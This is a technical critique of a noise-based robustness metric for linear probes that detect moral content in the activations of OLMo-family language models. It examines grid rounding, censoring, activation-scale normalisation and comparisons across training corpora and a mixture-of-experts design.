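Each noise level is about three times the one below it, and the protocol always rounds up to the next level. The table shows the formula applied to layers in which all sentences have the same margin.

| Margin | Exact σ* | Accuracy at σ = 3 | Accuracy at σ = 10 | σ* on the five-level grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 52.7% | 50.8% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 59.2% | 52.8% | 3 |
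| 1.0 | 3.95 | 63.1% | 54.0% | 10 |
| 2.5 | 9.9 | 79.8% | 59.9% | 10 |
| 4.0 | 15.8 | 90.9% | 65.5% | 10 (never failed) |

Raising the margin from 0.7 to 1 increases the exact value by about 40% but more than triples the recorded value. Raising it from 1 to 2.5 does not change the recorded value.

These jumps also affect an average over layers. *Output Dilution* gives the finished OLMo-2 1B an average critical noise of 3.81 in its text but 4.25 in a figure caption, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. A shift of one layer by one step, from 3 to 10, would produce it, because that raises the average of 16 layers by 7/16, or 0.44.

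Rounding can even reverse a ranking. Suppose model A has exact values of 2.9 and 2.9 at its two layers, and model B has 3.1 and 0.9. Their averages are 2.9 and 2.0, so A is more robust. Rounded up to the grid, A's values become 3 and 3, and B's become 10 and 1. The averages are then 3 and 5.5, so B looks almost twice as robust as A.

### Probes that fail without noise, and probes that never fail

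Critical noise is the smallest noise level at which a probe's accuracy is below 0.6. If the accuracy is 0.55 without noise, the critical noise is 0.1, the lowest level on the grid. A probe that works well without noise but fails at the lowest level gets the same value. In Reblitz-Richardson's June results, the late layers of OLMo-2 1B had a critical noise of 0.1 at step 0, before the model had learned anything. The value was low because there was no usable distinction for the probe to detect, so calling those layers fragile would be misleading.

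Probes whose clean accuracy is only a little above the threshold raise a similar problem. Suppose every sentence lies at the same distance m from the boundary, some on the wrong side. A probe with 96% clean accuracy then fails at a noise level of 3.6m, and one with 77% fails at 2.1m, although the distances are identical. Reblitz-Richardson gives this smaller gap between clean accuracy and the threshold as one possible reason why a harder set of sentence pairs, on which accuracy levelled off near 77%, showed lower critical noise than the standard set.

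Critical noise values are censored at the top of the grid. When the maximum is 10, a recorded 10 can mean that the probe failed at 10 or that it never failed. In the June results, every layer of OLMo-2 1B had the value 10 at step 4,000, which shows only that each layer's critical noise was above 3. The revised version extends the grid to 100, and the average at step 10,000 rises from 7.90 to 18.44. The revision also averages over ten draws of noise, but nearly all of the increase comes from the late layers, whose average rises from 10.0, the limit of the earlier grid, to 44.0.

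Researchers who average the noise level at which each layer fails have to decide how to count layers that never fail. In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson added noise to the router of a mixture-of-experts model, the component that chooses which parts of the network process each token. Eight of the 16 layers never failed. Counting them as failing at a noise level of 10 gives an average of 9.56, and leaving them out gives 9.13. The choice matters little here because almost all the other layers failed at 10. If all eight of the others had failed at 1, the averages would have been 5.5 and 1.

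Leaving out censored layers removes the most robust ones, and counting them at the maximum understates their robustness. Writing ">10" for them and reporting the median across layers is clearer. The median doesn't depend on how large the unknown values are, as long as fewer than half of the layers are censored.

### Random draws and small test sets

An accuracy near 0.6 on 96 sentences has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 96), or 0.05. On 16 sentences, the number available for a single moral category, the standard error is 0.12. The threshold is only 0.1 above chance, so a probe that guesses at random would reach it in about 3% of tests with 96 sentences and in 23% of tests with 16.

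The accuracy curve is also nearly flat where it crosses the threshold, so small errors in accuracy cause large errors in σ*. With equal margins, the exact crossing is at 3.95m. If the measured accuracies are too low or too high by 0.05, the crossing moves to 2.6m or 8.0m. A threshold of 0.75 would give a σ* of 1.5m, and shifting the accuracies by one standard error would move it only to 1.2m or 1.8m. A higher threshold therefore gives a more precise estimate of where a probe fails, but fewer probes start with accuracy above it.

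In the earlier example of a layer where every margin is 0.7, the expected accuracy at σ = 3 is 59.2%, just under the threshold. With a single draw of noise on 96 sentences, the measured accuracy would be 60% or higher about 45% of the time, and the layer's recorded σ* would then be 10 instead of 3. Averaging ten draws reduces this chance only to about 31%, because the expected accuracy is so close to the threshold. The protocol averages the accuracies before applying the threshold. Averaging ten separate values of σ* instead would mix 3s and 10s into a number such as 6.

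When Reblitz-Richardson tested the six moral categories separately in the finished OLMo-2 1B, a single draw gave unstable values for individual layers. When the values were averaged over ten draws, no category was clearly more robust than another. For instance, the average critical noise was 5.50 for sanctity/degradation (95% interval 3.6 to 8.6) and 4.81 for care/harm (3.5 to 8.0).

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they account for the randomness of the noise but not for the choice of the 16 test sentences or the 32 pairs that trained each probe. Small test sets also make the clean accuracies less certain. Reblitz-Richardson points out that a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

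### Averages over layers and tokens

Because the noise levels rise in multiples, an ordinary average depends mostly on the few layers with the highest values. For example, the average at step 10,000 is 18.44, and the published figures fit one layer at 100, four at 30, and an average of 6.8 for the other eleven. The layer at 100 contributes a third of the total. If it had failed one level earlier, at 30, that change alone would have lowered the average to 14.06. The median would not change, and averaging the logarithms of the values would reduce the effect. Neither replaces the full fragility profile, which shows which layers have the high values.

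The protocol averages a sentence's activations over its tokens and then adds noise to the average. Adding independent noise to each token before averaging would weaken the noise, because averaging T independent random numbers divides their standard deviation by √T. A nine-token sentence would get a third of the noise, so a layer tested on such sentences would have three times the critical noise σ*. Long sentences would also get less noise than short ones at the same σ. Values of σ* from papers that add noise at different points therefore cannot be compared directly.

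The same arithmetic explains part of a result in *Output Dilution*. Each layer of the mixture-of-experts model takes a weighted average of the outputs of eight small networks, called experts. The average critical noise was 1.8 when Reblitz-Richardson added noise to the experts' outputs before averaging, and 0.6 when the noise came after. If the eight experts have equal weights, averaging divides independent noise by √8, or about 2.8, which alone accounts for nearly all of the threefold difference. The result is therefore not evidence that individual experts encode moral content more securely than their combined output does.

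Gaussian noise on every coordinate also differs from the disturbances that activations undergo in ordinary use. *Latent Undertow* (2026) studied typing errors, and cites an estimate that over 40% of real user inputs contain typos or grammatical mistakes. A typo sharply changes the activations at the affected token, and the change fades within a few tokens. The change can break a probe that reads the activations of only one token. Averaging over ten tokens shrinks a disturbance confined to one of them to a tenth of its size, so the averaging in Reblitz-Richardson's protocol probably protects the probe against typos. σ* does not measure this protection.

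Activations vary slightly even when no noise is added, because rounding can differ from one run or machine to the next. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured how this affects probes that read the activations of a prompt. In 1,392 tests, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. It changed by up to 2.35 points while a model was writing its answer, because a rounding difference could change a word and therefore the text the probe read. Noise that pushes a good probe close to guessing is far stronger than the rounding noise in a prompt's activations. Critical noise is therefore better suited to comparing margins than to predicting when a probe will fail in use.

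### Calculating critical noise exactly

With a linear probe, the researcher doesn't need to draw random numbers. They compute the margin of each test sentence, put the margins into the formula for expected accuracy, and search for the σ at which the result is 0.6. A computer can find it by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

Reblitz-Richardson's revised paper adds a closed-form estimator that calculates accuracy under noise instead of simulating it. For three copies of a model, each trained further on different texts, the estimator gives 2.90, 4.11 and 4.63. The original coarse grid would have recorded these as 3, 10 and 10 if they were single-layer values. That grid had also given one comparison the wrong sign, as in the example of the two models above, and the exact calculation revealed the error.

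The exact calculation removes the rounding and the randomness of the noise. It also removes the upper limit of the grid, because a probe with a positive average margin and a clean accuracy above 0.6 always falls below the threshold at some finite noise level. The result is still uncertain because the set of test sentences is small, and it still depends on how the probe was trained. A probe with a clean accuracy below 0.6 still has no meaningful critical noise. The formula does not cover probes with curved boundaries, or noise that enters while the model is still computing.

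For a linear probe, the noise test therefore adds no information beyond the margins. If the margin of every test sentence were published, readers could calculate the critical noise for any threshold and see whether a few sentences with wide margins are raising the average.

### A checklist

A badly designed test still produces a plausible number. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) collects six such failures from research on how models represent morality and refuse requests. One test measured how strongly directions in a model's activations overlapped with its "moral" directions. At one token position, directions already known to be moral scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the cut-off of 0.557, which only 5% of random directions exceed. A low score at that position therefore could not show that a direction had nothing to do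 with morality. The known directions served as a positive control, a case where the right answer is known in advance.

For the noise test, a positive control is easy to build: artificial activations in which every margin is 1 should give a critical noise of 3.95, or 10 on the original grid. Before relying on a result, a researcher should also:

- report the clean accuracy of every layer, and leave σ* blank where it is below the threshold;
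- calculate σ* from the margins if the probe is linear, and otherwise use closely spaced noise levels and at least ten draws;
- mark layers that never failed as ">10" or ">100";
- work out beforehand how large a difference the number of test sentences can reveal;
- retrain the probes on several splits and from several starting points, and include that variation in the intervals;
- show the whole fragility profile, with the median as its summary;
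- state whether the noise came before or after averaging over tokens.

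## Comparing layers and training stages

A fragility profile lets a researcher compare the layers of one model, or follow the same layers through training. A layer's critical noise, σ*, depends partly on the size of its activations, so a high value is not enough to show that its moral representation is "robust, deeply embedded", the reading suggested by the description of *DeepSteer*. Reblitz-Richardson has had to correct a main finding because of this effect.

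### What different profiles could mean

| Profile | Meaning at face value | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak early layers, strong late ones | The model builds a secure moral distinction gradually | Activations are larger in late layers, so the same noise is relatively weaker there |
| Strong early layers, weak late ones | Late layers give up the distinction to make room for predicting the next word | The late probes hardly worked even without noise |
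| One weak layer | The distinction passes through a bottleneck | The probe at that layer is a bad one, or the grid exaggerates a small difference |
| Flat line | The distinction is equally secure everywhere | Every layer reached the top of the grid, or one word in the input carries the signal through all layers |

The untrained OLMo-2 1B has weak late layers, although it has not learned any moral distinction. In Reblitz-Richardson's June results, its average critical noise is 1.6 in the early layers, 0.6 in the middle ones and 0.1 in the late ones. The early layers probably keep the random starting embeddings almost unchanged, so a probe can recognise some individual words, and each further layer of random computation makes those words harder to recognise.

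A dip at a single layer is more simply explained by a badly trained probe than by a loss of information. Every layer adds its result to what it receives, so a real loss at layer 8 alone would require layer 8 to cancel the distinction and layer 9 to add it back. Training a few new probes would test whether the original was badly trained.

### The layer gradient in the June paper

Weak early layers and strong late ones are what Reblitz-Richardson found in the trained model. The June version of the paper gives these averages for OLMo-2 1B:

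| Training step | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 7.81 |
| 4,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 7.90 |
| 15,000 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.50 |
| 20,000 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.40 |
| 36,000 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 6.12 |

Probe accuracy hardly changed after step 4,000, but the early layers seemed to become steadily more fragile while the late layers stayed at the maximum. Reblitz-Richardson presented this growing gap as one of the paper's three main findings, and as evidence that testing with noise reveals changes that accuracy does not show.

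Some of the overall averages do not match the rest of the table. If there are five early, six middle and five late layers, the averages for steps 1,000, 4,000 and 36,000 match, but the average should be 8.7 instead of 7.9 at step 10,000, and 8.4 instead of 7.5 at step 15,000. The figures for individual steps are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

The June version tested noise levels only up to 10, so it could not show how robust the late layers were. It showed only that their critical noise at step 36,000 was at least 5.6 times that of the early layers. The revision tested stronger noise and found a ratio of 7 to 15 across checkpoints. It also found a larger fall in the average critical noise over all layers, from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. Testing stronger noise made both effects look larger, but it did not correct for differences in the size of the activations.

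### Why activations grow with depth

The activation scale, or RMS, is the root-mean-square size of a layer's activations. For n sentences and d coordinates, it is

RMS = √( (1/nd) Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼ² )

where hᵢⱼ is the value of coordinate j for sentence i. In OLMo-2 1B, the RMS grows about eightfold from the first layer to the last.

This growth is normal, because the residual stream is a running sum. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the sum tends to get longer unless each layer's contribution systematically points against the existing sum. If k contributions are independent and each has RMS c, their sum has RMS c√k. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the stream by √k to cancel this growth.

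A rough calculation shows that the eightfold growth is plausible. Each of the 16 layers makes two additions to the stream, one from its attention step, which combines information from different tokens, and one from its feedforward step, which processes each token separately. The first layer's output therefore contains two additions and the last layer's contains 32. If we ignore the original embedding and assume that all additions are the same size, the RMS would grow fourfold, or √(32/2), if the additions were independent, and sixteenfold if they all pointed in the same direction. The measured growth lies between these two estimates.

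*LayerRoPE* (2026) studied 16 language models and found that the weights that rescale their activations follow a regular pattern from layer to layer. It interprets the growth in activation size as a signal of depth that the network learns to use, rather than a defect. Whatever the reason for the growth, raw fragility profiles that rise with depth should be common, including for many properties unrelated to morality.

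In many models, this growth has little effect on what each layer computes. Llama and Qwen models rescale each layer's input to a standard size. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the result then depends much more on the direction of the activations than on their size. Noise of a fixed size therefore disturbs a late layer less than an early one. OLMo-2 rescales each layer's output instead of its input, so the argument doesn't apply exactly, but its layers still add their outputs to a running sum.

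### The same geometry at two scales

Suppose an early layer has an RMS of 0.13, a late layer has an RMS of 1.0, and the two are otherwise identical. Every activation in the late layer is then 7.7 times its counterpart in the early layer. In both layers, the moral and neutral sentences are arranged the same way and the average margin is 1.5 times the RMS.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
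| RMS | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Margin | 0.195 | 1.5 |
| Exact σ* | 0.77 | 5.9 |
| σ* on the original grid | 1 | 10 |
| Exact σ* divided by RMS | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The exact critical noise values for the early and late layers differ by a factor of 7.7, which rounding increases to ten, but the late layer separates the sentences no better than the early one. Dividing each value by its layer's RMS gives the RMS-normalised critical noise, which is the same for both layers.

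Growth in scale could produce nearly the whole profile of critical noise across the layers of the finished OLMo-2 1B. In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson reports a critical noise of at least 3 at 12 of the 16 layers, including at least 10 at the last three. These counts and the average of 3.81 fit four layers at 1, nine at 3 and three at 10. In a hypothetical model where only the scale changes, the exact σ* would rise by the same factor from each layer to the next, from 0.6 at the first to 4.8 at the last. The grid would record four layers at 1, eight at 3 and four at 10, one layer different from the real profile. The match shows that no other cause is needed to explain the profile, but it does not prove that scale is the cause, because the starting value of 0.6 was chosen to fit. Reblitz-Richardson now calls raw critical noise a "scale meter".

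### What remained after normalisation

Reblitz-Richardson had already written in the June version that activation sizes vary between layers and checkpoints, and that the result would be in doubt if the layer gradient vanished once the noise was scaled to each layer's RMS. That control had not yet been run. Reblitz-Richardson defended the use of raw units because each measurement used one probe and one set of activations, which kept the scale fixed. But the scale is fixed only within a single measurement, and a gradient compares measurements from different layers.

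For the revision, Reblitz-Richardson ran the control by multiplying the noise by the layer's RMS, which leaves the activations and the trained probe unchanged. This is safer than rescaling the activations and training new probes, because a probe trained for a fixed number of passes might learn a different boundary when its inputs are larger.

| | Raw noise | Noise scaled to RMS |
|---|---|---|
| Late layers compared with early ones | 7 to 15 times | about 1.8 to 2 times |
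| Average at step 4,000 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| Average at step 36,000 | 4.7 | 15.0 |

Most of the layer gradient disappeared, and at 8 of the 37 checkpoints the layers no longer followed the expected order. Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that the remaining factor of two is a real gradient, and has withdrawn the claim that average robustness declines after accuracy levels off.

The remaining differences are also small compared with the steps of the grid. If all five early layers had a normalised value of 10, two late layers at 30 and three at 10 would give a ratio of 1.8. A single layer moving from 10 to 30 would account for about all of the change in the overall average from 13.8 to 15.0.

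A flat average on this grid still rules out a large change across all layers. If the exact values are spread evenly between grid levels, doubling all of them would move about ten of the 16 layers up by one level. Increasing them all by 20% would move only two or three, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. Changes in opposite directions at different layers could also cancel out in the average.

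The correction weakens the main argument for using noise to study training, because much of the change that the noise tests seemed to show after step 4,000 came from the activations getting smaller. Each layer's normalised value is its raw value divided by the RMS of its activations, so if the raw average falls while the normalised average stays level, the RMS must have fallen in at least the layers that contribute most to the average.

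In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson explains that the problem was found in a fresh reading of the published results, after going unnoticed in earlier working sessions that covered the same numbers many times. That account wrongly attributes the revision's figures to the June version. It also describes the late layers as more fragile, although the June version found them more robust.

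### How a probe survives noise larger than the activations

A normalised value of 10 means that the probe stays above the threshold until the noise on each coordinate is about ten times the typical size of the activations. The probe can tolerate this much noise because it is affected only by noise along its own direction. This explanation comes from a calculation that is not in Reblitz-Richardson's papers.

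Take a layer with 2,048 coordinates and an RMS of 1, where a typical activation vector has a length of √2,048, or about 45.

Critical noise is about four times the average margin, so a σ* of 10 requires a margin of about 2.5, less than 6% of the activations' length. A probe that reads along the right direction can therefore detect a distinction that takes up a small part of the activations, even under random noise much larger than the activations.

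"Survive" is also a generous word here, because a probe at the 60% threshold is only slightly better than a coin toss.

Normalised critical noise also depends on the number of coordinates, so its values are not directly comparable between models of different widths. In a model with 4,096 coordinates and the same RMS, a margin equal to the same 6% of the vector's length would be √2 times as large, and so would the normalised critical noise.

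### What RMS normalisation does not correct

The RMS is a single number, so it doesn't measure how a layer's activations vary in different directions. Two layers can have the same RMS even if the activations vary in many directions in one layer and in only a few in the other.

The most extreme cases come from massive activations, which are single coordinates with values far larger than the rest. In Reblitz-Richardson's measurements, a single coordinate accounts for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the largest share in the assistant version of OLMo-3 7B is 1.4%. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* notes that in models that rescale each layer's input, a coordinate can grow very large without much changing what the next layer computes. The coordinate still raises the RMS, which then no longer reflects the size of the other activations.

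Normalising critical noise by RMS can make a layer look more fragile than it is if a single coordinate holds much of the variance. Suppose two layers have the same RMS and activations that average zero. In the first, all coordinates vary equally. In the second, one coordinate holds 59% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, so each of the others is only √0.41, or 0.64, times as large as a coordinate in the first layer. If the moral distinction lies in these smaller coordinates and is equally clear relative to their size, the second layer's normalised critical noise will be 36% lower. If the one coordinate held 32% of the variance, it would be about 18% lower.

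The distortion may be larger in real models because several large coordinates can move together. A measure called the participation ratio estimates how many directions share a layer's variance:

PR = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²

Here λₖ is the variance along the k-th principal direction. The principal directions are uncorrelated and together account for all the variance. The ratio is 1 if one direction holds all the variance and 10 if ten directions share it equally. Reblitz-Richardson found ratios of 1.0 for Qwen, 1.5 for Llama and 43 for OLMo-3. Qwen's largest coordinate holds 59% of the variance. If that coordinate were independent of the others, the ratio could be as high as 2.9 and would not be as low as 1.0. Much of the remaining variance probably lies in coordinates that rise and fall with the largest one.

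Standardising, which divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation, stops large coordinates from counting more than small ones. It raised the participation ratios to 39 for Qwen, 89 for Llama and 94 for OLMo-3. But it doesn't remove correlations between coordinates, and it can hide real differences in how much the model uses each one.

Reblitz-Richardson tested how far a direction linked to refusing requests overlapped with a set of moral directions, and two reasonable corrections gave opposite answers. After standardising, the overlap was 0.20, above the controls at 0.10. After removing the largest coordinates instead, it was 0.21, below the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no correction can fix a measurement like this, and that the researcher should measure at a different token or use a different prompt format.

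Massive activations do not affect all tokens equally, so it matters which tokens are measured. In Llama, the large coordinate dominates at the words of a request but not at the marker just before the assistant's reply. The moral probes take an average over all tokens of a sentence as input, so in such a model that average would include the large values.

### The whitened control

A stricter control would use noise with the same shape as the layer's activations. This is equivalent to whitening, which transforms the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and then adding ordinary noise. Reblitz-Richardson's revision describes a whitened control but does not include results from one. The noise would be

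ε ~ N(0, σ²Σ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. Directions in which the activations vary widely would get more noise, and directions in which they hardly vary would get less.

For 2,048 coordinates, the covariance matrix contains about 2.1 million different numbers, and 384 training sentences cannot determine them all reliably. For a linear probe that is already trained, however, most of them are unnecessary, because only noise along the probe's direction affects its accuracy. If s is the standard deviation of the sentences along that direction and every sentence has the margin m, the whitened critical noise is

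σ* ≈ 3.95 m / s

A researcher could calculate this from the probe's existing outputs. If s covers moral and neutral sentences together, it includes the gap between the two groups, so it grows with the margin and σ* can never rise much above 4. Measuring s within each group avoids this limit.

Such a control could show whether the shape of the activations explains the remaining twofold difference between early and late layers. If the difference persisted, it would mean that late layers separate moral from neutral sentences more clearly, relative to the variation within each group.

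### Harder sentences and a larger model

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the noise test with 200 compositional pairs, in which the action stays the same but the context changes its moral character. One pair contrasts lying to one's parents "to protect her younger brother" with lying "to humiliate" him. The average critical noise fell from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000. Both figures are averages over four random splits of the pairs, with a standard deviation between splits of at most 0.84.

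Reblitz-Richardson offers two explanations. The model's grasp of these distinctions may become more fragile because ordinary training text does little to reinforce it. The cause may instead be the small gap between this probe's clean accuracy and the threshold.

A third possible explanation is that the activations became smaller. These are raw values, and over nearly the same period the standard probe's raw average fell to about a quarter of its earlier value while its normalised average did not fall. Both probes use the same layers of the same checkpoints, so smaller activations could have lowered both results. The agreement between the four splits does not rule this out, because all four use activations of the same size. Repeating the test with noise scaled to the RMS would show whether any decline remains.

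The June version also includes a profile of OLMo-3 7B, a larger model with 32 layers, at five checkpoints. The average critical noise rose from 2.68 at step 0 to 5.14 at step 353,000, then stayed near 5.3 until step 1.4 million. It was about 2.0 in the early layers, 6.2 in the middle layers and 10.0 in the late layers. Reblitz-Richardson interpreted this as a second example of the layer gradient. But these are also raw values, and a growing activation scale would produce the same pattern in a larger model too.

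The larger model doesn't show the decline over training seen in the smaller one. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the models' checkpoints hardly overlap. The smaller model's checkpoints end at step 36,000, and the larger model has none between step 0 and step 353,000.

Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the most robust layer moved deeper during training, from layer 1 to layers 15 and 16, and then to layer 10 at the last two checkpoints. This is weak evidence of movement, because the late layers averaged about 10.0, the highest value the grid allowed, and layer 10 could at best tie with them. The software may have listed the first of several tied layers.

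### When raw and normalised values are valid

Reblitz-Richardson treats raw values as valid within a layer and requires RMS normalisation for any comparison between layers. The revision also treats raw comparisons of the same layer at different checkpoints as safe. Its own results contradict this, because the raw average over the same 16 layers fell by three quarters during training and normalisation removed the fall. Raw values from two checkpoints are comparable only if the layer's RMS stayed the same.

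Even at one checkpoint, different kinds of sentences can produce activations of different sizes. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson found a raw average of 5.02 for simple moral statements and 3.81 for short descriptions of dilemmas. After normalisation, both were 10.0. Normalisation therefore removes the evidence for a difference in robustness, but the two may still differ because 10 was the highest level tested.

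Raw σ* values remain useful when the disturbance has a fixed absolute size. If a process adds errors of 0.1 to every coordinate, raw σ* is the right measure of whether a probe will withstand them, and a layer with small activations really is more vulnerable.

| Comparison | Raw σ* | RMS-normalised σ* |
|---|---|---|
| Two probes on the same saved activations | Valid | Valid |
| Two layers of one model | Misleading if their RMS differs | Corrects for scale but not for shape |
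| One layer at two checkpoints | Valid only if the RMS is unchanged | Corrects for scale but not for shape |
| Two kinds of sentences at one layer | Valid only if the RMS is the same | Corrects for scale but not for shape |
| Resistance to errors of a known absolute size | Valid | Needs converting back to raw units |

A paper that lists each layer's RMS next to its raw critical noise lets readers make either comparison themselves.

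## Comparing models, training texts and kinds of moral content

Critical noise would be most useful for choices such as which texts to train on, which design to use or how large a model to build. Reblitz-Richardson has used it to compare three training texts, two model designs, two model sizes and several kinds of moral content. Probe accuracy was nearly the same across the options, but raw σ* differed by up to a factor of four. Activation scale can distort these comparisons, as it does those between layers, so the interpretation of a difference in σ* depends on whether it remains once the scale is matched.

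### Three training texts

Reblitz-Richardson took the checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B from step 1,000, when the model was still learning to separate moral from neutral sentences, and trained three copies of it further. The first was trained on fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Brothers Grimm and Andersen, the second on short declarations generated from templates, such as "Stealing is wrong", and the third on Darwin, as a control without moral lessons.

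All three copies were trained with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to some of them. Each copy was trained for 1,000 steps, with two passages of up to 1,024 tokens in each step. The total was about 2 million tokens per copy, roughly as many as the original training run used in a single step.

| | Moral stories | Moral declarations | Darwin |
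|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the corpus in tokens | 247,000 | 500,000 | 420,000 |
| Peak probe accuracy | 74.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Average σ* | 7.38 | 5.63 | 6.94 |
| Layers with a dip in σ* | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Training loss, start to end | 4.3 to 4.0 | 5.5 to 1.0 | 5.0 to 4.4 |

The accuracies differ by one sentence out of 96. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that the choice of training text changes how robust a moral distinction is but not how accurately a probe can detect it.

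The averages look more precise than they are. If every layer with a dip has a σ* of 3 and every other layer has 10, the averages come out at exactly 7.38, 5.63 and 6.94. Stories and declarations would then differ only in four layers, each by one level on the noise grid, and stories and Darwin would differ in a single layer.

None of the texts made the model more robust. The starting checkpoint had an average σ* of 7.81 and a peak accuracy of about 80%, and all three copies ended up slightly lower on both measures after training. The moral stories reduced σ* the least.

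### What remains when the scale is matched

The scale problem can affect this comparison too, because further training can change the size of a layer's activations. Reblitz-Richardson at first considered the comparison safe because it uses the same layers in copies of the same checkpoint. The three conditions were also less alike than the paper suggests. The declarations are twice as long as the stories, although the paper describes the corpora as equal in size. With the same number of training steps, one copy was trained on its stories about eight times, and another on its declarations about four times.

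A later run with the scale matched gave a σ* of 1.37 for the declarations and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two texts. The value for the declarations was 0.44 below the average of the other two, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.91.

The exact raw values for the three copies were 2.90, 4.11 and 4.63, so the lowest was 1.47, or 34%, below the average of the other two. After matching, the declarations were 24% below the average of the others. In percentage terms, scale therefore explains about a third of the difference. Comparing the raw gap of 1.47 directly with the matched gap of 0.44 would wrongly suggest about two thirds, because the first is in raw activation units and the second is in multiples of the activation scale.

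The evidence for the remaining difference is weak. The interval only just excludes zero, and it cannot account for variation between training runs, because Reblitz-Richardson trained only one copy on each text. A second copy trained on the same stories would start from different random additions to the weights and might end with a different σ*. Nobody has measured this variation, but training several copies on each text would do so with modest compute.

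Copies with equal peak accuracy can also differ in accuracy at other layers, because the peak is the accuracy of the best layer only. With equal distances from the boundary, a probe with 65% clean accuracy fails at about half the noise level of one with 75%. The declarations may therefore have lowered σ* by making some of the weaker layers less accurate. A table of clean accuracy for every layer of each copy would show whether they did.

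### Did memorised templates cause the difference?

Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that the model memorised the templates behind the declarations. Memorising patterns such as "X is wrong" would give it narrow features at many layers, which would classify the test sentences correctly but with small margins. Stories express moral content in many ways, so a model trained on them would need broader features.

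The training losses support the first part of this explanation. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. For the declarations, the loss fell from 5.5 to 1.0, which means that this probability rose from about 0.4% to 37% for a typical token, so the model clearly learned the templates. For the stories, the probability rose only from 1.4% to 1.8%.

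It is unclear whether this learning made the margins smaller. Unlike the Darwin text, the declarations are both moral and repetitive, and either property could have lowered σ*. Training on a fourth corpus of repetitive non-moral sentences, such as "Copper is a metal", would separate the two effects. If memorised templates are the cause, these sentences should also lower σ*, while the declarations' moral claims in varied wording should not.

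The declarations also changed the model's predictions far more than the other texts did. Any text that changed the model as much might have lowered σ*, even without templates. Reblitz-Richardson measured σ* every 100 steps, so the existing data could show whether σ* fell along with the loss. Even a close match would not show whether repetition or the amount of change was responsible.

### A mixture-of-experts model

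In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the weights of a layer's feedforward step. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that step with many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This lets the model store more without much more computation per token.

OLMoE, another open model from Ai2, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. For each token, a router scores the experts and picks the top eight. The layer then adds a weighted average of their outputs to the residual stream. Each token uses only 1.3 billion of OLMoE's 6.9 billion parameters, which makes the model comparable with the dense OLMo-2 1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters and the same number of layers and coordinates.

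Reblitz-Richardson ran the standard test on both finished models. Each model made one error in 96 sentences at its best layer, an accuracy of 99.0%. The average σ* was 0.92 for OLMoE and 3.81 for OLMo-2, about four times as high.

The raw gap may be larger than measured because the noise grid covers a limited range. The published figures for OLMoE are consistent with five layers failing at 0.1, four at 0.3, four at 1 and three at 3. Since 0.1 was the lowest level tested, those five layers may have failed at weaker noise, and the last three layers of OLMo-2 had the highest value the grid allows. OLMoE's lower clean accuracy explains some of the gap in the first four layers, where the probes scored 79–86% on OLMoE and 94–97% on OLMo-2.

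### Many copies, weak signal

Reblitz-Richardson found that moral distinctions could be detected in the output of almost every expert in a model with 64 experts per layer. Of the separate probes trained on each of the 1,024 experts across all layers, all but four scored above 75%, and at the best layer even the weakest exceeded 84%. The router treated moral and neutral sentences almost the same, with a difference of at most 1.8% in any expert's probability of being chosen.

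The same pattern held at 11 checkpoints from OLMoE's training. Average accuracy at the best layer stayed between 92% and 94%, but the five best experts changed almost at random from one checkpoint to the next, so there was no stable group of "moral experts" that a developer could monitor or remove.

Reblitz-Richardson describes the moral information in OLMoE as redundant but fragile. The redundancy is less striking than the number of probes suggests, because every expert received the same input. That input, the averaged activations of the sentence, already contained the moral distinction, so an expert can pass it on without having learned anything about morality. Running the same test on experts with random weights would show how much of the accuracy comes from the input alone.

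### Output dilution

Reblitz-Richardson attributes OLMoE's lower σ* to output dilution, meaning that averaging over experts makes the feedforward step's output very small. To measure this, Reblitz-Richardson ran 100 texts through both models and recorded how much each feedforward step's output varied between texts. The variation was 74 times larger in the dense model, averaged over the layers.

| Layer | OLMoE | OLMo-2 1B | Ratio |
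|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.003 | 0.45 | 167 |
| Third | 0.051 | 0.27 | 5 |
| Ninth | 0.008 | 0.46 | 60 |
| Last | 0.096 | 8.78 | 91 |

Averaging cannot easily produce a gap this large. Averaging eight independent outputs with equal weights shrinks them only by a factor of about 2.8, as it does with noise, which leaves a factor of about 26 unexplained. The 56 experts that the router does not choose contribute nothing to the average. Most of the gap must therefore come from something else, such as smaller outputs from the individual experts or larger ones from the dense model.

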